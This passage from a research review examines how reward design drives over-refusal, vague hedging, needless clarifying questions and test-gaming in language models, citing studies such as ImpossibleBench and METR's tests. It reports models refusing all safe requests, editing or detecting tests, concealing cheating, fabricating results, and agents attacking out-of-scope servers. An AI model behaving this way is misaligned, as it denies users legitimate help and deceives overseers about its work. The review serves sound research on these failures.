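Each φᵢ is a number that describes the response, such as the probability, according to a judging model, that it contains a refusal or judgmental language. Mu and colleagues choose the weights wᵢ using sample responses already ranked by written rules, so that, as far as possible, the better response in each pair scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one.

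Under this formula, the reward for a bare refusal depends on the request. In a simplified version of the rules, a brief refusal is "ideal" for a request the model should refuse and "unacceptable" for one it should answer. In a side experiment with hand-set weights, Mu and colleagues gave 1 point for an ideal response, −1/3 for an unacceptable one and −1 for disallowed content. The total reward is the sum of these points and the reward model's score.

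They compared this reward with two alternatives, one trained only on helpfulness data and another that added human safety labels. Researchers on the team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data and reward | Unsafe responses | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% |
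| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rules avoided most of the extra refusals but allowed some unsafe responses that the human labels prevented. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of responses with the rules and 0.2% with the human labels. The model trained on human labels also refused a request for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

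The 15.3% comes from a second attempt. In the first, the model trained on human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the training comparisons for safe requests included a bad example, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data was only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the policy refuse every safe request.

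Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding needless refusals to all the comparisons for safe requests, as bad examples. The new reward model scored these refusals lower, and most of them disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward caused the over-refusal. The reward also doesn't have to favor refusing by much, since nearly equal scores were enough to cause it.

The corrected reward model still encouraged too much caution. In an experiment with a smaller policy, adding the rules to this reward model reduced over-refusal by about 16 percentage points, so a rule that penalizes needless refusals can partly compensate for a reward model that fails to penalize them.

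### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, which it had used to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. This made its behavior depend heavily on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks material in response to one prompt, but refused to give the same details when the request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

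The new reward scores the response and not the decision to refuse:

r = h × s

Here s is safety and h is helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
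|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly full answer with a minor violation | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns almost no reward because it is unhelpful. The last row shows that enough helpfulness can make up for a minor violation, which may be a weakness.

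The formula can still reward unnecessary caution. Suppose a full answer would be safe and have a helpfulness score of 0.95, but the safety scorer might misclassify it as a severe violation. If the chance of that error is above about 47%, the full answer earns less on average than the 0.50 for a polite refusal with alternatives. A constructive refusal then replaces a bare one as the safest way to earn reward.

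To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one to refuse and one to give what they call safe completions. They graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal getting 1. The model trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, but the gains on harmless and ambiguous requests were small.

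So most of the improvement came from better refusals. A model that explains why it won't help with a crime is more helpful than one that says only "I can't help with that", but the explanation doesn't reduce over-refusal, because the model was right to refuse. The small gain on harmless requests is more relevant to over-refusal, although an average helpfulness score doesn't show how many of those requests the model refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) deliberately avoids changing which requests the model refuses and tries only to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

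Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy reached similar conclusions. They judged 90% of responses from the model trained on safe completions to be safe, compared with 87% from the other model. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

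### Answers too vague to be wrong

A model can also keep its reward high by hedging, or giving an answer so general that a judge finds little to object to. This works when the judge penalizes errors more than omissions.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a good answer contains eight specific facts. The model gets each fact right 95% of the time. A judge deducts 3 points for every false statement and 0.1 for every missing fact. The full answer loses an average of 8 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.2 points. "It depends on your circumstances, so please consult a doctor" contains none of the facts and loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 points, so the vague answer scores higher. If the judge deducted 0.2 points per missing fact, the vague answer would lose 1.6 points and the full answer would score higher.

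The calculation resembles the one for saying "I don't know", but it applies to each fact separately. The model can state the facts it is very likely to get right and leave out the rest, which is often what a user would want. A lopsided policy also leaves out facts that the model would get right often enough to be useful.

Hedging is harder to detect than refusal because a vague response still looks like an answer. A refusal classifier like Meta's could miss it. The therapy recommendations and the stock phrases in Anthropic's models may be examples of hedging, since neither is strictly a refusal.

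A comparison in *Llama 2* shows that a rating scale can reveal differences between models that don't appear in a count of safety violations. Human raters scored responses from 1 to 5, where 3 could mean that a response was safe but unhelpful. Falcon, another chat model, usually replied in one or two sentences. It broke safety rules about as often as one of Meta's models, but its average rating was much lower because many of its safe responses scored only 3. However, the comparison doesn't show that a safety reward made Falcon's replies short.

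Meta also found that some of its safety training made answers vaguer. It put a safety instruction, such as a statement that the assistant is responsible, before dangerous prompts, then trained the model to give the resulting responses without the instruction. This improved bad responses but could make good ones less relevant and fill them with generic concerns. Meta therefore kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. That filter can reject vague answers only if vagueness lowers their safety score.

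Meta's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, suggest that its training didn't generally reward vagueness. Meta counted only answers that were both truthful and informative, and its largest model's score rose from 50.18% to 64.14% after chat training.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the judge. A direct experiment would train the same model twice, changing only the penalty for omissions, and count the correct facts in each version's answers.

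### Other reasons a model refuses

Comparing o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two models in use in 2025, shows how hard it is to attribute refusals to the reward. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful in every category. But the models also differed in architecture, training data and general capability.

OpenAI's safety policy had changed too. Under its earlier policy on illegal activity, models were supposed to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model can give a broad overview of common methods used by car thieves. A model that refused to give this overview under the old policy was doing what its designers wanted. Yuan and colleagues consider the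 stricter policy appropriate for early models, which were less able to handle nuance.

The two similar models provide better evidence because their architecture and training were the same except for the reward and the example responses they imitated before reinforcement learning. But the better results may be partly due to those examples and not only to multiplying the two scores.

When Mu and colleagues kept the rule-based reward but left out the safety examples that the model normally imitates first, the model refused safe requests more often. Training data can also act through the reward. In their first attempt, which used human labels, unbalanced comparisons produced a reward model that hardly penalized refusals, so the data and the reward were not separate causes.

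Some refusals may reflect limited ability. If a model can't tell a harmless question containing the word "bomb" from a dangerous one, refusing both may be the best it can do under a strict safety reward. The model that judges responses can have the same limitation. Mu and colleagues' smallest judge identified the features of a response correctly 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. Policies trained with larger judges refused fewer safe requests even though the reward formula and the policy's starting ability stayed the same, so a more accurate judge was enough to reduce over-refusal.

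## Asking too many clarifying questions

A model can also put off a task by asking the user a question. Rewards for clarifying questions are closer to an explicit intent reward than rewards for abstention or safety are, because the questions are meant to find out what the user wants. But asking usually takes less skill than doing the task, and a model rewarded for asking may ask even when it already knows enough to do the task.

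### When a question is worth the interruption

A clarifying question helps when the expected gain in success outweighs the burden on the user. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides that burden into three parts: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits for a reply, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too many questions.

Suppose a correct date converter would save the user 60 minutes, and a question costs the user 5 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. Asking then pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 5/60, or about 8 percentage points. Here are two invented cases:

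| Situation | Success without asking | Success after a reply | Expected gain | Net of the 5-minute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code mixes two calendars | 50% | 90% | 24 minutes | +19 minutes |
| The code plainly uses one calendar | 90% | 91% | 0.6 minutes | −4.4 minutes |

A reward for success alone favors asking in both cases, even when asking raises the chance of success only from 90% to 91%. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues warn in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2025) that without a penalty for long conversations, an agent could keep asking questions forever, since every reply makes a correct answer more likely.

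### Paying for the question itself

The problem gets worse if the reward also pays for good questions. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, trained models to ask about pictures when the answer depends on something the picture doesn't show. For example, whether a driver may use the left lane depends on the country. The reward for a question is the sum of five terms:

| Term | Reward |
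|---|---|
| Format | +0.5 if it ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, otherwise −0.5 |
| Relevance | +0.3 if it has a specific form and a keyword for the missing kind of information, +0.1 for only one of these, −0.1 for neither |
| Novelty | +0.3 if it shares few words with the user's question, −0.1 if it shares many, −0.3 if it nearly repeats it |
| Similarity | 0 to 1, for closeness to a reference question that people have checked |
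| Resolution | +0.5 if the reply changes the model's answer, otherwise −0.3 |

A well-formed question earns at least 0.8 even if the reply changes nothing, and up to 1.8 if it also matches the reference. The resolution term doesn't depend on whether the new answer is correct, so a reply that turns a right answer into a wrong one earns the full 0.5.

A useless question can score above zero. One user showed a 12-hour clock and asked for the time on a 24-hour schedule, which depends on whether it was morning or evening. An untrained model asked, "What is the current time on a 24-hour clock?", essentially repeating the user's question. Even if the reply left the answer unchanged, the model's question would earn about 0.2 or more under these rules, because it is short, contains the right keywords and isn't quite a copy.

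However, these points can't make Cao and colleagues' system ask more often, because a separately trained controller decides whether to ask. The model that writes the questions trains only on cases where something is missing. Each of its rollouts is a question, so they all receive the same 0.8, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average.

A model can learn to ask too many questions when a single policy chooses between asking and answering. Suppose it would answer correctly 90% of the time with or without a reply to its question, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Answering immediately earns 0.9 points on average, while asking a well-formed question first earns 1.7, because the question itself earns 0.8.

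The terms for form also seem to improve the questions, so removing them isn't an obvious solution. Cao and colleagues scored how well their smallest model's questions resolved ambiguity. The score fell from 0.248 to 0.145 without the resolution term, and to 0.107 without the novelty term.

They also tested a version that skips the controller and always asks. On ClearVQA, which mixes clear and ambiguous questions about pictures, their largest model got 20.5% right when it always asked and 34.5% with the controller. Needless questions can therefore come with worse answers, as well as taking up the user's time. But the controller's precision and recall imply that it still asked for clarification on roughly 81% of the ambiguous questions and 75% of the clear ones, so asking less often may not explain the whole difference.

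### Users who never lose patience

In that experiment, GPT-4o played the user and supplied a plausible reply to each question. A simulated user doesn't have to stop other work to answer, and it won't give up on the agent after too many questions. If the final score counts only correct answers, there is no penalty for asking questions. A designer has to add one separately, as Sun and colleagues did by deducting points for questions that took the user extra effort.

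Pu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent is merely told about the cost. They removed necessary information from tasks that require many steps, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated user. They then varied how the instructions described the user. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress on the task |
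|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Whether those 80 are worthwhile or a nuisance might depend on whether the user is waiting anyway or in a meeting. The simulated user was equally available in every condition, so training an agent only on task success in this setting would have given it no incentive to stop at 124.

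### Budgets and discounts

A budget limits how many questions an agent can ask before it loses points. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, used one to train a simulated household robot on a task called Ask-to-Act. The user asks for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to explore and ask yes-or-no questions to find out which one. Its reward at each step is

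r₁ × success + r₂ × subgoal + r₃ × useful question − r₄ × over budget − r₅

Each named event counts as 1 if it happens on that step and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty applied at every step. A language model that knows which cup the user wants judges which questions are useful. The budget is normally K, the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. A useless question within the budget earns no reward, but the only penalty it incurs is the per-step one.

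In homes that the robot hadn't seen before, the results were:

| Training | Success rate | Questions asked, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful examples | 48.2% | 1.5 times |
| Reward for success only | 0% | none asked |
| Reward for subgoals, such as picking up the right cup | 34.9% | 3.8 times |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 times |

The robot with the full reward succeeded most often but asked far more questions than it needed to. If it trained with the normal budget, it presumably went over the limit regularly and was penalized for it. The reward for useful questions may not be the cause, because the robot trained on subgoals had no such reward and asked even more. GPT-4o, which had no training on this task, also asked 2.3 times the minimum number of questions when given a complete description of the home and some worked examples.

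Ramrakhya and colleagues then trained robots with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4. Larger budgets led to more successes and more questions. To choose a budget, the designer needs a separate estimate of how much a question burdens the user. The designer also has to know K for every training task, which is possible in a simulated home but difficult for most real requests.

Another approach is to discount the reward as the conversation gets longer. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a reward of

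answer quality × γⁿ

where n is the number of steps in the conversation and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one question in the two-calendar case raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. In the one-calendar case it lowers the reward from 0.90 to 0.82. The discount therefore gets both cases right.

But a discount removes a percentage of the reward, so a question reduces the expected reward least when the model is unlikely to succeed. If a reply would raise the chance of success from 10% to 12%, asking raises the expected reward from 0.100 to 0.108, even after a 10% discount. By the earlier estimate, that question would save the user 1.2 minutes but take up 5. Subtracting a fixed amount per question avoids this problem, though the designer still has to choose the amount.

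### Penalties that fade behind final success

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined several penalties in AgentAsk, a small model that monitors messages between AI agents working as a team. When one agent passes work to another, AgentAsk can ask either of them a question. This is only analogous to questioning a user, since no person has to reply, but each question still takes time and computation.

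Each decision earns a local reward with three parts:

- Asking earns +1 if no further question is needed afterwards and −1 if one is. Staying silent earns 0.
- AgentAsk loses λ × max(c − 1, 0), where c counts its recent questions, so an isolated question is free.
- Output in the required format earns a small bonus.

AgentAsk can earn the full +1 by asking a pointless question when the message was already clear, because no further question will be needed afterward.

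A reward for the team's final success gets more weight as training goes on. Lin and colleagues intend this to stop the model from settling on behavior that scores well locally but doesn't help the team. The added weight should discourage questions that cause failures, but only the penalty for frequent questions discourages pointless ones that don't change the final result.

Removing that penalty made the system slower and less accurate on MBPP, a set of programming problems. In this comparison, a team without AgentAsk has a latency of 100 and an extra cost of 0:

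| Reward | Accuracy | Latency | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.55% | 103 | 7.7 |
| Without the penalty for frequent questions | 81.34% | 118 | 9.6 |
| Final success only | 79.66% | 123 | 13.2 |

Training on final success alone gave the worst accuracy and the highest cost. On a set of mathematics problems, the extra cost was 81.6, compared with 6.1 for the full reward. Some of this increase may come from AgentAsk asking longer questions rather than more of them. When Lin and colleagues removed only the format bonus, which is meant to keep the output brief, the extra cost on the same problems rose to 27.7.

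### Paying for what the reply adds

A reward can also depend on how much the reply to a clarifying question helps, as in CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* The model answers questions about tables and passages, some of which leave out a detail such as the year. Its reward has three parts: a score for how closely the final answer matches the correct one, a reward for each clarifying question, and a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask.

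To set the payment, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, with the user's reply and without it. The payment is

0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with reply) − log P(correct answer, without reply)]

The difference in brackets can't go below −0.5 or above 2. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the question earns about 0.42. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the question earns 0, however well the model worded it, which closes the main loophole in rewards for form.

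The reward still differs from the question's value to the user. Because of the logarithm, a reply that raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 4% also earns 0.42, even though the answer will almost certainly still be wrong. The formula also doesn't subtract anything for the user's time.

The bonus provides a charge for needless questions. It relies on labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

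| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A model that can't tell whether a request is clear or ambiguous will earn a higher average bonus by asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. If not asking about a clear request also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one in two. The bonus therefore favors asking in doubtful cases.

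Li and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Answer scores run from 0 to 1:

| Reward in addition to the answer score | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Payment only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
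| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus made the model ask questions much more often, on both ambiguous and clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, and the model asked about 26% of the clear ones. If the test set has the same mix, about 60% of the requests that prompted a question were clear. The model's answers were still the best of the four, so a designer who looked only at the answer score would have missed the unnecessary questions.

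The same reward had a different effect on other starting models. Gemma-2-9B learned to ask clarifying questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. So the 26% isn't an inevitable result of the reward, although each figure comes from a single run. When Li and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, the original model asked less often on both kinds of request.

The quality of the simulated user also affected how often the agent asked questions. Li and colleagues normally used GPT-4o, which was given the user's intended meaning and told to answer in under 20 words. When they replaced it with a 3-billion-parameter model, the replies were often wrong. In one case the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the simulator named a different one. The trained agent then asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. Asking less is sensible when replies are unhelpful, but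 this also means that an agent trained with an unusually helpful simulator may learn to ask more than real users would find useful.

### Needless questions in long tasks

Pu and colleagues also measured how efficiently released models ask questions. On 100 incomplete tasks from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions over 300 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186. When the models could ask questions, the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts rose by 32 percentage points for both, so GPT-5.2 used about 2.6 times as many questions for the same gain.

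A judging model checked the runs that contained questions and labeled 38% of GPT-5.2's as over-clarifying, compared with 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and between 8% and 15% for the other three models. It also found runs in which a model asked too little, including 21% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A model that asks many questions can therefore still fail to ask an important one.

GPT-5.2's frequent questions were more useful on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where it asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A high question rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model asks too many questions.

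These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides their rewards for asking questions.

### Always asking and never asking

In the earlier three-option example, a needless question earns the most reward once intent has enough weight. That is a reason to expect that such a reward could make a model ask about everything, but none of these experiments isolates a reward that did.

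The closest case comes from Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it with a bonus for asking, both with and without a reward for informative replies. Both versions asked at similar rates, but the version without the reward scored close to zero on the answers it gave after a question, so it had learned to ask without learning to use the reply. The version with the reward was still somewhat selective, asking questions in response to about 54% of ambiguous requests and 18% of clear ones.

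Models that hardly ever ask questions are easier to find than models that ask too many, but the reward isn't clearly the cause here either. The household robot trained only on success never asked, but it also never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. Li and colleagues' model asked no questions in tests before reinforcement learning, which may be why it asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous requests after training with a reward for answers alone.

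AgentAsk may be another example. Lin and colleagues report accuracies for a version trained with PPO that match those of the teams without AgentAsk to two decimal places, on all five benchmarks and in all four teams. This could be because the model never asked anything, or because of a copying error.

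## Passing the grader while ignoring what the user wanted

Task success becomes the easier reward to earn when the grader checks less than the user asked for and nothing else in the reward makes up the difference. Suppose the user asks for a date converter that uses no outside libraries, but the tests only check whether it handles leap years. Code the model writes itself passes 35% of the time, while code that uses a library passes 90% of the time. A model trained on the tests alone will learn to install the library.

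An intent term can correct this if it is accurate enough. Let d be the chance that the intent scorer catches a forbidden library, and f the chance that it wrongly penalizes code without one. If intent has weight k, the library earns 0.9 + k(1 − d) on average and the honest attempt earns 0.35 + k(1 − f). The honest attempt earns more if

k(d − f) > 0.55

With a perfect scorer, any weight above 0.55 is enough. If the scorer catches only half the libraries, the weight has to exceed 1.1, and if it also penalizes a tenth of the honest attempts, the weight has to exceed about 1.4. A scorer that penalizes libraries and honest attempts equally often is useless at any weight. Raising the weight to compensate for a poor scorer brings back the earlier danger that asking a needless question earns the most reward.

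### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models put passing the tests ahead of doing what the user wanted, by giving them tests that no correct program can pass. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects). A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. A "conflicting" change adds a contradictory test, so the function must return both 2 and 3.

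The strictest instructions, used for the main results, tell the model to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions. A pass shows that the model gives up the specification when it can't satisfy both the specification and the tests. It doesn't show that the model gave up a response that would have satisfied both, since no such response exists.

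GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The 54% is stronger evidence that it ignored what the user wanted, because a model could mistake one altered value for a real requirement, but two contradictory tests can't both be correct. Some models passed by editing the tests. Others wrote objects that count as equal to anything, returned a different answer on the second call, or added code that detected the test. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

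The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time with the strictest instructions and as much as 92% with looser ones. The loosest version asked the model to "pass all tests", so a model that cheated was partly following instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed that phrase and asked only for code that followed the specification. On SWE-bench, looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

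Models also cheated less when they could stop and flag a task for a human. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A reward based only on passing tests gives no credit for flagging a task, the same as for a failed attempt.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior outside programming. They hid shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code, and recorded whether models used them. Explicitly forbidding the shortcuts reduced their use by all five models in that experiment but didn't eliminate it.

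The two studies' findings seem to conflict on how difficulty affects cheating. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder games, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the altered versions of easier tasks. A likely explanation is that a harder game lowers the chance of winning honestly but leaves the shortcut as easy as before. In ImpossibleBench, an honest attempt never passes, so an easier task may just be easier to cheat on.

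### Training that rewards hacking and training that doesn't

These studies tested finished models, so they can't show what training contributed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) measured cheating on ImpossibleBench before and after different kinds of reinforcement learning. It used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and versions of it first trained to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. The constitutions gave different reasons to obey. One simply said that its rules were binding, and another derived them from American interests.

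One kind of training deliberately used coding tasks with loopholes. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild part of a software library without using the original, which was installed but forbidden. This is very close to the date converter example. The other kind was ordinary coding training on bug fixes, with the tests restored before grading so that editing them earned nothing. These are the rates of cheating on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks:

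| Model | Before | After ordinary coding training | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | not tested | 38% |
| Constitution with binding rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Constitution based on American interests | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

On the altered SWE-bench tasks, ordinary coding training reduced cheating in both models that received it. In this experiment, then, reinforcement learning on code didn't by itself teach a model to cheat on tests. The evidence comes from only one run per model, and both models had already been trained not to game evaluations. Khursheed and colleagues didn't give the original gpt-oss-20b ordinary coding training.

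Training that rewarded hacking taught all three models to cheat more on LiveCodeBench, despite the constitution. The gap between 52% and 13% is probably weak evidence about the two constitutions, because repeated runs of the same training also varied widely.

Worryingly, ordinary coding training made the model with binding rules exploit flawed grading more often. Khursheed and colleagues also used School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks that state a flawed grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". The model exploited the grading on 23% of these tasks before the training and 30% afterwards.

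### Reasoning training and instructions

A grader can also be accurate but check only part of the request. Training on mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer. If the user also asked for no commas, a correct answer earns the same reward with or without them.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, MathIF, to measure this. It has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three output constraints. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.71% of the problems.

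They also trained four models with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. In a second version, the model earned an extra 0.1 for including the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer:

| Starting model | All constraints met: before / after / after with bonus | Mathematics score: before / after / after with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% / 9.52% / 10.95% | 1.21 / 14.58 / 11.17 |
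| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% / 10.48% / 14.52% | 13.59 / 28.39 / 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% / 8.33% / 7.62% | 18.91 / 24.88 / 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% / 7.85% / 7.86% | 20.68 / 32.61 / 32.66 |

Without the bonus, all four models got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. But the declines in instruction following are equivalent to 2, 23, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, so only Qwen2.5-7B's decline is large enough to be convincing. The scores also had little room to fall, since no model initially met all the constraints on more than 16% of the problems.

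Instruction following can also decline without reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-7B learned by imitating another model's written reasoning instead, its instruction-following score fell even further, to 7.86%. Long reasoning may be part of the problem, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

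Another experiment kept the reward the same and varied how much a model could write during training. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model met every constraint rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, but its math score fell from 36.13 to 28.73. With a limit of about 8,000, the share fell to 14.29% and the math score rose to 39.82. A reward for correct answers may therefore weaken instruction following when it encourages longer reasoning, but it doesn't always do so.

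### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a user needs to hear that a question can't be answered. A person who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight, needs the model to ask for the weight rather than guess. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, which is the opposite problem from a model that says "I don't know" to everything.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. A response counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. The paper reports that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though one of them, s1.1, was more accurate on ordinary reasoning questions.

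However, that figure is weak evidence about rewards, because the habit of always answering might have come from the examples the two models imitated. One model was a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen. Fu and colleagues list the Llama model and a closely related s1 model as trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning for reasoning.

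Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of successive Tülu 3 checkpoints is more relevant. The model abstained on a smaller share of unanswerable questions after the stage that used reinforcement learning with verifiers. This stage rewarded correct mathematics and compliance with output constraints. Abstention fell even though part of the reward was for following instructions, presumably because learning to meet a word limit doesn't help a model recognize that a question lacks information.

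The models may recognize the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't.

Ravikumar argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) that rewarding correct answers teaches models a general habit of committing to an answer. He cites an experiment in which training on school mathematics, without any tools, made models more likely to invoke tools they didn't have. If he is right, rewarding success can make a model less attentive to the user's needs on tasks very different from the ones being scored.

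### Cheating in a recent frontier model

This behavior persists in more capable models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal the cheating. R&D World reports that, in its documentation, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

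The cheating was common enough to make the model's ability hard to measure. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the estimate is 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

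Khursheed and colleagues point to two other incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training that rewards rule-breaking could be one factor. But neither these incidents nor METR's results show which reward, if any, caused the behavior.

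### Adding a reward for intent

The most direct evidence that an intent term helps is still the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Their agent got worse at following preferences when trained on success alone, but better when trained with the composite reward. However, those preferences were about how the agent dealt with the user, not about cheating on tests.

Fu and colleagues' bonus for reasoning markers is a more distant analogue, because the designers chose the marker format and the user didn't ask for it. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B still recovered most of its lost instruction following, but it scored 3.59 points lower on mathematics. The bonus made almost no difference to the larger of the two models specialized in mathematics, and the smaller one did slightly worse.

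Khursheed and colleagues added a reward for following the constitution to the training that rewarded hacking. In each training step, about a quarter of the text the model produced was answers to separate questions about its rules, including ones about not gaming a metric, and a judging model scored these answers. The resulting models cheated on ImpossibleBench at least as much as models trained with ordinary chat as the added material.

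GRPO probably explains much of this, since it compares rollouts only within a prompt and the judge never scored the coding tasks. A rollout that cheated on a coding task therefore kept its full advantage, no matter how well the model answered questions about cheating. The added reward helped, however, on School of Reward Hacks, whose single-turn tasks are more like those questions. The two models exploited the grading on 26% and 24% of those tasks, compared with 37% for both when the added material was chat.

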